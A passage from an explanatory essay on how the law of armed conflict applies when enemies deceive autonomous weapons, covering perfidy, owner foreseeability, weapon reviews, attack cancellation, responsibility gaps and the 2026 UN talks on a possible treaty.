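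Even if a machine can be a victim of perfidy, the treaty bans only perfidy that kills, injures or captures someone, so it doesn't cover soldiers who fool a drone just to escape. The rule against misusing the red cross is stricter. Biggerstaff notes that painting the emblem on an ordinary military truck breaks it even if no one is harmed. It is unsettled whether a pattern that only software classifies as a red cross also breaks the rule.

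Kwik is also tentative about whether tricking a weapon into seeing dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military compound counts as using human shields. He leans towards no, because the trick puts no real civilian in danger, but he accepts that there are reasonable arguments for either answer.

### What should the weapon's owner have foreseen?

Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to deceptions that the owner could foresee and identify. A weakness that the owner's testers found is therefore the hardest to excuse. The commander may still use the weapon lawfully where the weakness can't hurt civilians, such as far out at sea, but using it unchanged in a town would be difficult to defend. A published weakness is nearly as hard to excuse, at least if it affects the same kind of system, because a competent owner follows such research. An owner also can't avoid responsibility by not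 testing, since it must do everything feasible to verify its targets.

Fault is hardest to judge when the trick is new. Researchers have reported since 2019 that specially trained opponents can beat learned policies, so an owner can foresee that some unknown maneuver will probably work against its drone. No deception could ever excuse an owner if that general knowledge were enough to establish fault, yet requiring knowledge of the exact maneuver would excuse owners whenever the maneuver was new. A sensible middle course is to expect owners to take general precautions against unknown tricks, such as staying away from civilians, keeping wide margins and having someone watch the weapon, and to fix or withdraw the weapon once they learn of a specific flaw.

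The ICRC takes a similar position, saying that users must understand how a weapon might respond to tampering, spoofing and other countermeasures. In its view, a user who activates a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is launching an indiscriminate attack.

It is less clear how far an owner must go to secure the weapon itself. The CCDCOE analysis suggests that feasible precautions include protecting a missile's controls against hackers, but it acknowledges that states haven't yet explicitly accepted such a duty.

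### Reviewing the weapon and calling off the attack

Before adopting a new weapon, a state party to Additional Protocol I must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, which in war should include use against an enemy who tries to deceive it. The ICRC notes that deception makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even a review done in good faith can miss a hidden flaw. Kwik says commanders may rely on a favourable review but must stay alert for signs in the field that something is wrong.

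The ICRC also requires a new review when a software change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. An owner that retrains a targeting policy after every new enemy trick would therefore need a review each time, as well as new tests.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch and applies once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Under Additional Protocol I, a person or an ordinarily civilian object is presumed civilian if there is doubt about whether it is a lawful target. Users can't act on doubt they don't know about, so the ICRC wants designers to let them monitor a weapon and switch it off in time. Where that is impossible, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself. It adds that these features alone don't fulfil the user's duty.

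Calling off an attack can itself raise a legal problem if the munition is already in the air. In another of the Estonian centre's cases, an attacker learns that its missile is heading for an occupied house and steers it into an empty car park. The centre concludes that this is a new attack on a civilian object and apparently unlawful, even though the attacker had a duty to call off the first one. Other lawyers treat the diversion as part of cancelling the attack, which is more workable for a commander with seconds to act.

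### If nobody intended the deaths

A state can be responsible for a violation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The International Criminal Court can generally convict only people who meant to cause a result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If a drone strikes a clinic because of a flaw its designers missed and its commander had never heard of, probably nobody meets that standard.

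The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this makes such weapons unethical, because nobody could justly bear the blame for what they do. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to such critics in 2013 that a human still decides to use the weapon and can be responsible for that decision. Schmitt's point covers a commander who sends a drone into a town knowing that it can't tell clinics from barracks, but not one who took every reasonable care. The law doesn't convict a careful pilot whose bomb goes astray either, so this gap in responsibility isn't unique to autonomous weapons. They could widen it, though, by spreading decisions among programmers, testers and commanders who each know only part of the risk.

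Sometimes the enemy who deceived the weapon can be held criminally responsible. Whoever marked the ambulance did intend the result, and a court could convict that person if it had the evidence. But when the deceiver only wanted to avoid being hit and the weapon's owner couldn't have known, there is still no one to convict.

Evidence would be hard to get. If a drone followed a false position, its log may record a lawful flight. In one of the Estonian centre's cases, two states struggle for control of a missile until it crashes into a neighbourhood, and investigators can't establish who was steering it. Boothby raises a harder possibility, in which one side's AI picks the target and the other side's AI interferes, causing the weapon to attack civilians. He asks whether criminal law can sensibly deal with such a case.

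### Does the law need new rules?

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike, and require that a human be able to step in.

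Whether the first ban would cover learned policies depends on how the word "sufficiently" is read. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it works after launch. A frozen policy doesn't change, but research on adversarial policies has shown that its makers may not be able to predict what it will do against an opponent that behaves strangely. It might still be allowed if separate limits kept its effects predictable. A policy that only flies the weapon would fall outside the proposal, because the ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention.

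Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. The United States has resisted a binding treaty, and in a 2018 paper for the UN talks it argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. They have a reasonable case, since the existing rules apply to every weapon and already prohibit the worst conduct in the hospital and ambulance cases. A strict ban on use near civilians could also lead commanders to choose less accurate weapons.

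The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits, but replies that states disagree about what those limits are and that a treaty would settle the matter. It probably would for the weapon's user, since a user who obeyed the proposed rules would never knowingly send an autonomous weapon near the hospital or the ambulance. But the proposal doesn't regulate the deceiver, so it would leave open whether the owner of the dummy was attacking the patients.

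States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to do so. States undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

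Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked a binding mandate alone, and either could still do so in 2028.
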